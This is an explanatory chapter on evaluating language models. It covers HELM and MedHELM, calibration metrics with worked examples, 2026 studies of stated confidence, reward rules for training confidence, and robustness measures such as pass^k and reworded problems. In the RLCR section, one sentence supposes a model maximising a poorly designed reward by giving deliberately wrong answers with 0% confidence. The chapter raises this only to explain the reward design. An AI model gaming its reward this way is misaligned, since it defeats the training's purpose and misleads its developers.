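HELM's most important limitation for evaluating reasoning is its prompts. They were short and generic, with up to five solved examples, and usually asked for the answer straight away, except in the mathematics tests, where the examples included worked steps. Liang and colleagues expected that asking for a chain of thought more widely would raise scores and might change the findings. The 2022 set-up would leave out most of what makes current reasoning models good.

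The prompts also suited some models better than others. The developers of T0++ had designed it to work without examples, but HELM gave it five. The choice of examples could also affect scores. On NaturalQuestions with a source text, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets. Most models varied much less, typically by under 3 points. The team warned, however, that three sets and at most 1,000 items per test might be too few to make every difference statistically significant.

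The team could not rule out contamination either, because most developers disclosed little about their training data. It also could not guarantee that each dataset measured what it was meant to measure. In summarisation, the accuracy column measured how closely a summary matched a reference, but Bommasani and colleagues report that human raters judged the references to be worse than the models' own summaries. A high score on the two summarisation rows was therefore weak evidence of a good summary.

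HELM also produces a lot of numbers. Thirty models with up to 98 filled cells each give nearly 3,000 for the core scenarios alone. One model rarely beats another in every cell, so ranking the models requires deciding how much weight each cell gets. Liang and colleagues left that problem to future work. They doubted that any one formula could suit everyone, but they accepted that single numbers are useful in practice, as GDP and calorie counts are.

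### A grid for medicine

Other researchers have kept HELM's method but changed the scenarios and metrics. The software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists versions for images, audio, tables, business and medicine. Stanford put the software into maintenance mode in June 2026.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) changed the grid substantially for medicine in *MedHELM*. They noted that models already scored about 99% on a standard set of medical exam questions, while only 5% of evaluations in the field used real patient records. They listed the tasks medical staff do, and 29 clinicians checked and extended the list. The final version has 121 tasks in 22 groups, from suggesting diagnoses to assigning billing codes. The team then found or built at least one test for each group, for a total of 35 tests at first and 37 in the journal version, *Holistic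 evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). Fifteen of the 22 groups still depend on a single test.

MedHELM adds scenarios but reports fewer metrics on each than HELM does. It scores each test with one quality metric suited to that test and estimates what each model costs to run, but it does not report calibration or robustness separately. MedHELM is therefore holistic mainly in the range of work it covers, and it could miss a sharp drop like TNLG's on NarrativeQA.

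Thirteen of the tests ask for free text, such as a clinical note, which can't be marked against an answer key. Instead, a jury of three language models rates each text for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury, the team compared its ratings with those of clinicians on 56 texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury scored 0.47 against the clinicians, who averaged 0.43 among themselves. This is limited support for the jury, because the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on the clinical notes alone the jury scored 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46.

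The jury is also expensive. Bedi and colleagues estimated that running OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini on all 35 tests cost at most $39, while grading its free-text answers cost up to $766.

The new rows changed the ranking of the nine models. DeepSeek-R1 stayed near the top, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on medical work, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. With nine models, each place is about 11 percentile points, so Gemini fell roughly four places. The sample is small, but a hospital that had chosen Gemini because of its general ranking would have ended up with one of the weaker models for medical work.

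## Does a model know when its answer is likely to be wrong?

The charity in the HELM example wanted to know which of a model's decisions a person should check, but GPT-J's confidence did not help identify them. Here, a model "knows" that an answer is likely to be wrong if it gives that answer lower confidence than it gives to others. Confidence is an estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the chance that an answer is right.

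A model's confidence can be used to identify its likely errors if the model discriminates well, meaning that its right answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones. Good calibration means that confidence matches how often the model is right, and a model can have either good discrimination or good calibration without the other.

### Three models that are each 80% accurate

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Model A's stated confidence is 80% on every answer. Model B's is 100% on right answers and 0% on wrong ones. Model C's is 99% on right answers and 95% on wrong ones.

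The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total. Zero is perfect.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs here, and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence:

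AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what random numbers would get.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs neither bins nor pairs. If *c* is the confidence as a fraction, and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier = average of (*c* − *z*)²

Lower is better. The score depends on calibration and discrimination together, and also on accuracy.

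| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 99% | 95% | 0.182 or 0.198 | 1 | 0.181 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. Model C is badly overconfident, but a user who noticed that its answers at 95% confidence were always wrong could find all 20 mistakes. The Brier score ranks A above C, even though C's confidence is more useful to that user.

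Calibration is often easier to repair than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A tester with some graded answers could relabel Model C's 99% as 100% and its 95% as 0%, which would turn it into Model B. Relabelling can't help Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence. A report therefore needs to measure both qualities.

Model C has two ECE values because testers draw the bins in different ways. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the 90–100% bin. Their mean confidence is 98.2% and their accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0.182. With ten bins of ten answers each, the 20 wrong answers fill two bins with a gap of 0.95, and the 80 right answers fill eight bins with a gap of 0.01, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.198. The first figure is lower because the model was slightly underconfident on its right answers, which cancels some of its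 overconfidence on the wrong ones when they share a bin.

The difference can be much larger for a model that states 80% when right and 81% when wrong. Its ECE would be 0.002 with equal-width bins and 0.322 with equal-count bins, and its AUROC would be 0. Very small bins exaggerate miscalibration. If a bin holds one answer, its accuracy is 0% or 100%, so even a well-calibrated 80% shows a gap of 80 or 20 points. ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the binning rule is reported with it.

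Errors cancel in real results too. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a separate program that predicts whether a model's answer is right. On computer security questions where the program's confidence was 70% to 80%, it looked well calibrated because its mean confidence was 76.1% and the model's accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning trace, and 90.6% otherwise. Correcting for topic and for trace features like this one cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

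In selective answering, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The tester reports coverage, the share of questions answered, along with accuracy on those questions. At a threshold of 97%, Model C has 80% coverage and 100% accuracy. Model A answers either every question or none, depending on the threshold.

High discrimination means that a good confidence threshold exists, and good calibration lets a user choose it in advance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, so answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Model B scores 80. Model A is 80% confident in every answer, so it correctly declines to answer and scores 0. Model C is more than 90% confident in every answer, so it answers everything and scores 80 − 180 = −100.

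### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token and then choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can use the probability of "D" as the model's confidence in D, as the HELM team did. This method is harder to use with free text, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "15 km/h" and "fifteen kilometres per hour", split its probability between them. Many companies also don't give users these probabilities.

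Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning trace has usually stated the final answer already. If the trace for the cyclist problem ends with "so the average speed is 15 km/h", the model will almost certainly write 15 next, whether or not the method was sound. The probability of the final answer then mostly measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to make a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

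Much of the uncertainty comes earlier in the trace, such as when the model chooses a method, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine the probabilities of a whole trace into one number. Token probabilities are therefore less useful for reasoning models, as Kumaran (2026) shows in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In four models that answered without a trace, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In reasoning models that advantage disappeared, and stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

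Stated confidence is what the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. It works with any model and needs only one run, so most recent studies use it. But the numbers are often coarse. On one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models.

A tester can also run the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs give 15 km/h, the confidence in that answer is 80%. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and a mistake the model makes consistently will receive high confidence. For example, a model that always averages the two speeds would give the same wrong answer in all ten runs when the second leg lasts 3 hours.

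### Stated confidence in 2026

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models had to choose one of four options and state a probability. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

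Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, which is also worse than it would have scored by stating 50% confidence for every answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model and tied for the best Brier score, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as Gemini's. Yet the volunteer answered only 70.5% of questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini.

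The Brier score rewards accuracy, so the two scores alone don't show whose confidence was more informative. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative, at least on these questions.

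Comparisons between companies are less reliable because some OpenAI and older Gemini models declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books. The test counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so these models' scores partly reflect how they handle copyright.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions, and published their analysis plan in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic questions from the law school entrance test and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

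Hard questions usually differ from easy ones in subject as well as difficulty, so the LifeEval test varies only the difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. For the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, compared with a real figure of 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, compared with 92.0%.

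The five reasoning models were far better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. They also showed a much weaker hard-easy effect. The reasoning models may have seen the life tables in training, but the chat models may have seen them too.

Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, questions whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. In his experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. The model then saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". The first prompt had not mentioned this second step. If confidence mainly tracked correctness, it should predict right answers about as well as it predicts commitment. Across eight models, confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The gap was about as large for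 reasoning models as for the others.

A model might roughly estimate its chance of being right, report that estimate as its confidence, and commit to an answer whenever the estimate is high enough. Confidence would then predict commitment better than it predicts correctness, even if it were based only on evidence about correctness.

To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain in the four models that answered without a reasoning trace. The remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This is good evidence that something besides correctness affects stated confidence. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence behind an answer. Stated confidence is still somewhat useful, and all the models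 abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models on work closer to an analyst's job. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, about a synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents. In one condition they had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to search the whole collection. Accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower when the models had to search.

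Of the wrong answers in the buried condition that came with a stated confidence, 72% had a confidence of 80% or more. However, the marking program rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", and a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. A high share also does not by itself show bad calibration. A model that states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though all its wrong answers have 90% confidence.

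Accuracy at a given level of confidence is more informative:

| Model and condition | Answers with confidence of 90% or more | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, whole collection | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5, whole collection | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

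GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by about 16 points in both conditions. It gave every answer in the first condition a confidence of 90% or more, so its scores would have given a user little help in choosing which answers to check. Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of its confidence range until the evidence was buried. The marking problem affects both models, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller.

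### Why the studies disagree

On ConfidenceBench the best models look about as good as a person, and on LifeEval the reasoning models are nearly perfect. Models do much worse on *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions about many languages and cultures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for first on ConfidenceBench, has an ECE of 39.1 percentage points there. Most of the models tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they stated more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2 had the lowest ECE, 34.1 points, which the paper generously describes as reasonable calibration even though it means an average gap of 34 points between confidence and accuracy.

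The kind of question probably explains much of this. Models seem to adjust their confidence well when the prompt shows that a question is hard, and much less well when the problem is a gap in what they know or have found. On LifeEval the difficulty is visible in the prompt, since a 1-year margin is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one. The unknowable questions on ConfidenceBench are just as easy to recognise. But a question about an unfamiliar culture may look like any other factual question, and nothing in a folder of documents shows that the model has missed one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) also found severe overconfidence on open mathematical conjectures.

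The measures differ as well. Kumaran's AUROC figures compare right and wrong answers within one benchmark, where the questions are often similarly hard. Pooling easy and hard questions makes discrimination look better, because the score improves when a model's confidence is lower on a hard law school puzzle than on school science. Results from a single benchmark are therefore more relevant to a user who asks many similar questions.

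### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has reported calibration error alongside accuracy from the start. The testers prompt models to give a confidence with each answer, then compute a root-mean-square calibration error. They square the gap in each bin, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. With ten equal-count bins, Model C has an ECE of 0.198 but a root-mean-square error of 0.425, so the exam's figures are not directly comparable with ECEs from other papers.

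*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test of the same name, reported a calibration error above 70% for every model. The errors are now much lower. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which includes models up to Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, the most accurate model gets 54.80% right and has a calibration error of 39. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the third model as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also lists GPT-5.4 Pro, with an accuracy of 44.32% and a calibration error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7, with an accuracy of 36.20% and an error of 47.

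A model's calibration error can fall without the model becoming more cautious. A model that claims 94% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 86 points if it gets 8% right, and 39 points if it gets 55% right. The leader's figures would fit such a model, but the runner-up's would not. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so the runner-up's average confidence was at most about 67%. The two models just below the leader have almost the same accuracy, but a user could trust one model's confidence much more than the other's.

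Faulty answer keys raise the error, because a model that is right and confident appears wrong and confident. After Zhai and colleagues revised the exam, the error fell for all seven models with published figures:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
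| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.94% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

Each model's calibration error fell by about as much as its accuracy rose, as one would expect if its confidence stayed the same and only the marking changed. Incorrect answer keys explain some of the apparent overconfidence on the exam, but most of it remains after the corrections.

### Training a model to state its confidence

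Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues added one. Their method, RLCR, asks for a confidence *c* with each answer and gives the reward

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy and the second subtracts the squared error from the Brier score.

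Suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right. The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *c* equals *p*. It then equals *p*², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average. Without the first term, the reward would be −(*c* − *z*)², and a model could get the maximum every time by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule written differently, with a reward of 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, for stated confidence *c*. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%). A model that stated 36% confidence for every answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model had learned to give higher confidence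 to answers that were more likely to be right, as well as to lower its confidence overall.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. Another program can then look up the missing fact before the model answers. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of this gain may be due to formatting, since the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

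Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a limit on what these rewards can do. Before training, the three small reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of their answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution of stated confidence the confidence prior.

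Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model states 30% confidence once in a thousand answers, training barely strengthens that response, even when 30% would be ideal. The model instead learns to shift between a few high values. After RLCR training, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

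Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The team sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 60%, so right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. Across all 50 responses, the targets average 60%, as good calibration requires, while still separating right from wrong. The team chose equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the training would also cover low confidence. For wrong responses, they trained the model only on the stated confidence, so that it would not copy bad reasoning.

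The results below are averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge. ECE is in percentage points and AUROC is multiplied by 100.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3% | 71.9 | 34.4 | 45.4% | 65.7 | 46.9 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 64.2% | 73.2 | 31.5 | 43.9% | 64.2 | 51.5 |
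| RLCR | 65.3% | 82.4 | 14.5 | 44.0% | 69.4 | 31.2 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 86.3 | 8.6 | 45.7% | 71.3 | 18.2 |

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy in mathematics but did little to improve confidence estimates, and it made calibration worse in other subjects. RLCR helped a great deal even without CalibSFT, so the confidence prior limits this kind of training but doesn't prevent it from working. CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

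All this training used mathematics problems. Outside mathematics, even the best version in the table has an ECE of 18.2 points, about twice its ECE in mathematics, and its AUROC is only 5.6 points higher than before training. A developer who wants reliable confidence on legal questions would probably have to train the model on legal questions too.

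## Does a correct answer survive repetition and rewording?

Running a question several times is one way to estimate a model's confidence, but the results are also worth reporting because one correct answer is weak evidence that the model will be right every time. A company that uses a model to check invoices, for example, will give it thousands of similar items, worded in slightly different ways, and needs it to get them all right.

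A tester can ask again in three ways:

- Run the same item again. A model that gives the same outcome each time is consistent.
- Reword the item without changing the answer. A model that still gives the same answer shows invariance.
- Alter the item so that it has a new, known answer. A model that switches to the new answer shows equivariance.

Invariance and equivariance are both kinds of robustness. HELM's misspellings tested invariance, and its hand-rewritten film reviews tested equivariance.

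The cyclist problem shows why a tester needs all three. Suppose one model has memorised that the answer is 15, and another always averages the two speeds.

| Test | Second leg of the ride | Right answer | Memorised answer | Average of the speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording again | 2 hours at 20 km/h | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| New wording, with a courier instead of a cyclist | 2 hours at 20 km/h | 15 | 15 | 15 |
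| New speed | 2 hours at 30 km/h | 20 | **15** | 20 |
| New time | 3 hours at 20 km/h | 16 | **15** | **15** |

A memorised answer stays correct when the question is repeated, and when it is reworded as long as the model still recognises the problem, but it is wrong as soon as a number changes. Averaging the speeds is harder to detect because it still gives the right answer when only a speed changes. A change exposes a shortcut only if it breaks something the shortcut depends on, so changing each quantity in turn is better than changing one at random.

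*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same contrast to look for memorisation. The researchers took school arithmetic problems that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing a reasoning trace. They then made two variants of each problem, a paraphrase and a version with exactly one number changed.

### At least one of four, or all four

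Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model solves an item with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The score for a whole test is the average over its items.

Suppose two models are both 80% accurate. The steady model always solves the same 80% of the items and never solves the rest. The erratic model solves each item with probability 0.8.

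| Attempts | Steady, pass@k | Steady, pass^k | Erratic, pass@k | Erratic, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

Accuracy alone does not determine these figures. Raising 80% to the fourth power gives 41%, which is correct for the erratic model but far too low for the steady one.

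Which model is better depends on the user. A programmer with good test cases can run the erratic model four times, keep whatever passes, and solve almost everything. Even without a way to check answers, taking the most common of five would make the erratic model right at least 94% of the time. Neither method helps the steady model. But if nobody checks the answers and the same job has to succeed four days in a row, the steady model succeeds on 80% of jobs and the erratic model on 41%. Users can also learn which jobs the steady model can't do.

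Pass^k mixes consistency with accuracy, so a model that is always wrong scores zero even though it is perfectly consistent. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is closer to a measure of inconsistency alone. With four attempts, the gap is 0 for the steady model and 59 percentage points for the erratic one.

Testers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs, and the better way is to count sets of runs. Suppose a model gets an item right in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every set of four contains a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Raising the success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48% for pass^4, but this method gives results that are too high on average.

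### Three scores for the same rewordings

Rewording produces a score for each kind of change, and testers combine those scores in different ways. They can take the average, take the worst, or divide the average by the original score to see how much of the performance is left. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Typing errors | Irrelevant sentence | Average of the three | Worst | Average ÷ original |
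|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 85% | 85% | 55% | **75%** | 55% | 0.83 |
| Q | 80% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 70% | **68%** | 0.88 |
| R | 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 56% | **0.97** |

A different model ranks first under each method. The average suits someone who expects to meet all three kinds of change about equally often, while the worst case suits someone who can't control how people will word their questions. The ratio is the easiest to misread because it favours models with low original scores. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25% before and after any rewording, which gives it a perfect ratio of 1, so the ratio is only useful alongside the original score.

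When a tester scores each item by its worst result across versions, as HELM did, the score tends to fall as versions are added, even if the wording makes no difference. A model with a 90% chance of solving each version of an item has a 73% chance of getting all three right if there are three versions, and a 35% chance of getting all ten right if there are ten. The tester therefore has to report the number of versions, and should ideally run the original wording the same number of times for comparison.

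*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts "flips", cases where a model answers the original problem correctly and a version with the same meaning incorrectly. It uses 677 pairs of school arithmetic problems. The two problems in each pair differ only in the characters' names or in how numbers are written, such as "60%" and "60 percent". The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. At normal settings, the erratic model would flip on 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) even if rewording had no effect. Another 16% would go from wrong to right, so its accuracy would stay at 80%.

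*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a study of how to predict which answers will hold up, uses a harsher rule. It takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and rewrites them in seven ways. If the largest drop in accuracy is 10 percentage points or less, the model's success on that problem counts as "robust". If it is 25 points or more, the success counts as "spurious". Six of the rewrites keep the answer the same. The seventh inserts a premise that conflicts with the other facts given, so a model should reply that the problem can't be solved. A model that handles the other six but tries to solve the contradictory version can therefore get the same label as a model that fails because of a single typing error. Separate scores for invariance and equivariance would distinguish these two faults.

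Changing how a problem is presented takes less work than rewriting it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes a way to make such changes on a large scale, for any set of mathematics problems in LaTeX, a common format for formulas.

Simple typing errors can lower a recent model's scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), wrong keystrokes cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88% to 77% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 95% to 79% on PIQA, which tests practical common sense. Swapped letters lowered accuracy by only 1 and 7 points. In the model's thinking mode, wrong keystrokes lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points across the tasks, and the paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption. That conclusion seems premature, because the samples had only 100 questions and the ordinary mode's losses of 11 and 16 points on these two tasks are not clearly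 smaller. Typing errors are also an imperfect test of invariance, since a badly damaged word can make a question harder for anyone.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known test with altered numbers is now mostly of historical interest. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a number of people to be whole. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and tested 25 models on them.

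Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the original questions, though for some, such as GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst versions was more than 12 points for Google's small Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

A second experiment added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on problems like this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from all these results that the models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating reasoning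 steps from their training data.

The variation between versions is weak evidence for that. On 100 independent questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would differ by about 18 points by chance alone. The gap expected from chance would be smaller here, because some templates are easy every time and others hard every time, but a gap of 12 to 15 points is not obviously surprising. It arises mostly because these models got a fair number of school problems wrong, which their accuracy already showed.

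In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested the drop in accuracy from the original questions on 20 of the models. Their analysis allowed for some templates being harder than others, and the change was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of those eight models.

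The failures differed among the eight models. Phi-2 still failed on altered problems after the researchers reworded the worked examples in its prompt, but not when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. It apparently had more trouble with arithmetic than with working out what to do. For two other models, the best explanation the researchers found was that the models were repeating patterns from training.

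These objections are good, but they don't show that the other 12 models were robust. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of 3 or 4 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the problems that contained irrelevant remarks, where the largest drops were far too big to be chance. The 2024 results still show that some models, mostly small ones, relied on familiar problems and were easy to distract, though they never established that language models in general can't reason.

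Having the model write a program does not always make its answers more robust either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method in which the model writes code was the least robust of those tested on GSM-Symbolic. The model could already do school arithmetic, so running code added little. When the model translated a problem into the wrong program, running that program reproduced the mistake, whereas a written reasoning trace left some chance of recovering.

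*ReverseMath* (2026) alters problems in another way, by swapping the answer with one of the given facts. For the cyclist, a reversed problem might state that the average speed was 15 km/h and ask for the speed of the second leg (20 km/h). A model that had memorised 15 would get this wrong, but one that averages speeds would still get it right because the two legs still take the same time.

There is little evidence on how changing the numbers in a problem affects today's strongest models. Długosz and colleagues tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters, and GSM8K problems are too easy to challenge current models much.

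### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's exam, released on 24 November 2026, does cover current models, and it combines repetition with variation. Kelly and colleagues collected failures people had shared on social media and sorted them into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following a rule exactly. They then wrote new seed questions. Each had to test a single skill, be easy for an ordinary person, and make a model's failure look absurd.

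The exam's 544 prompts form 136 families and cover 20 of the skills. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Only 112 prompts are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

The strictest measure is family pass^4. As Faisal describes it, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The team ran each prompt six times, so it presumably estimated the published figure from sets of four runs, like the 15 sets above.

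One wrong answer to a prompt therefore lowers family pass^4 as much as getting that prompt wrong every time. The score also doesn't show whether a model answered the same prompt inconsistently or failed on a variant. Kelly and colleagues also measure ordinary pass^4 on single prompts, which helps to separate the two.

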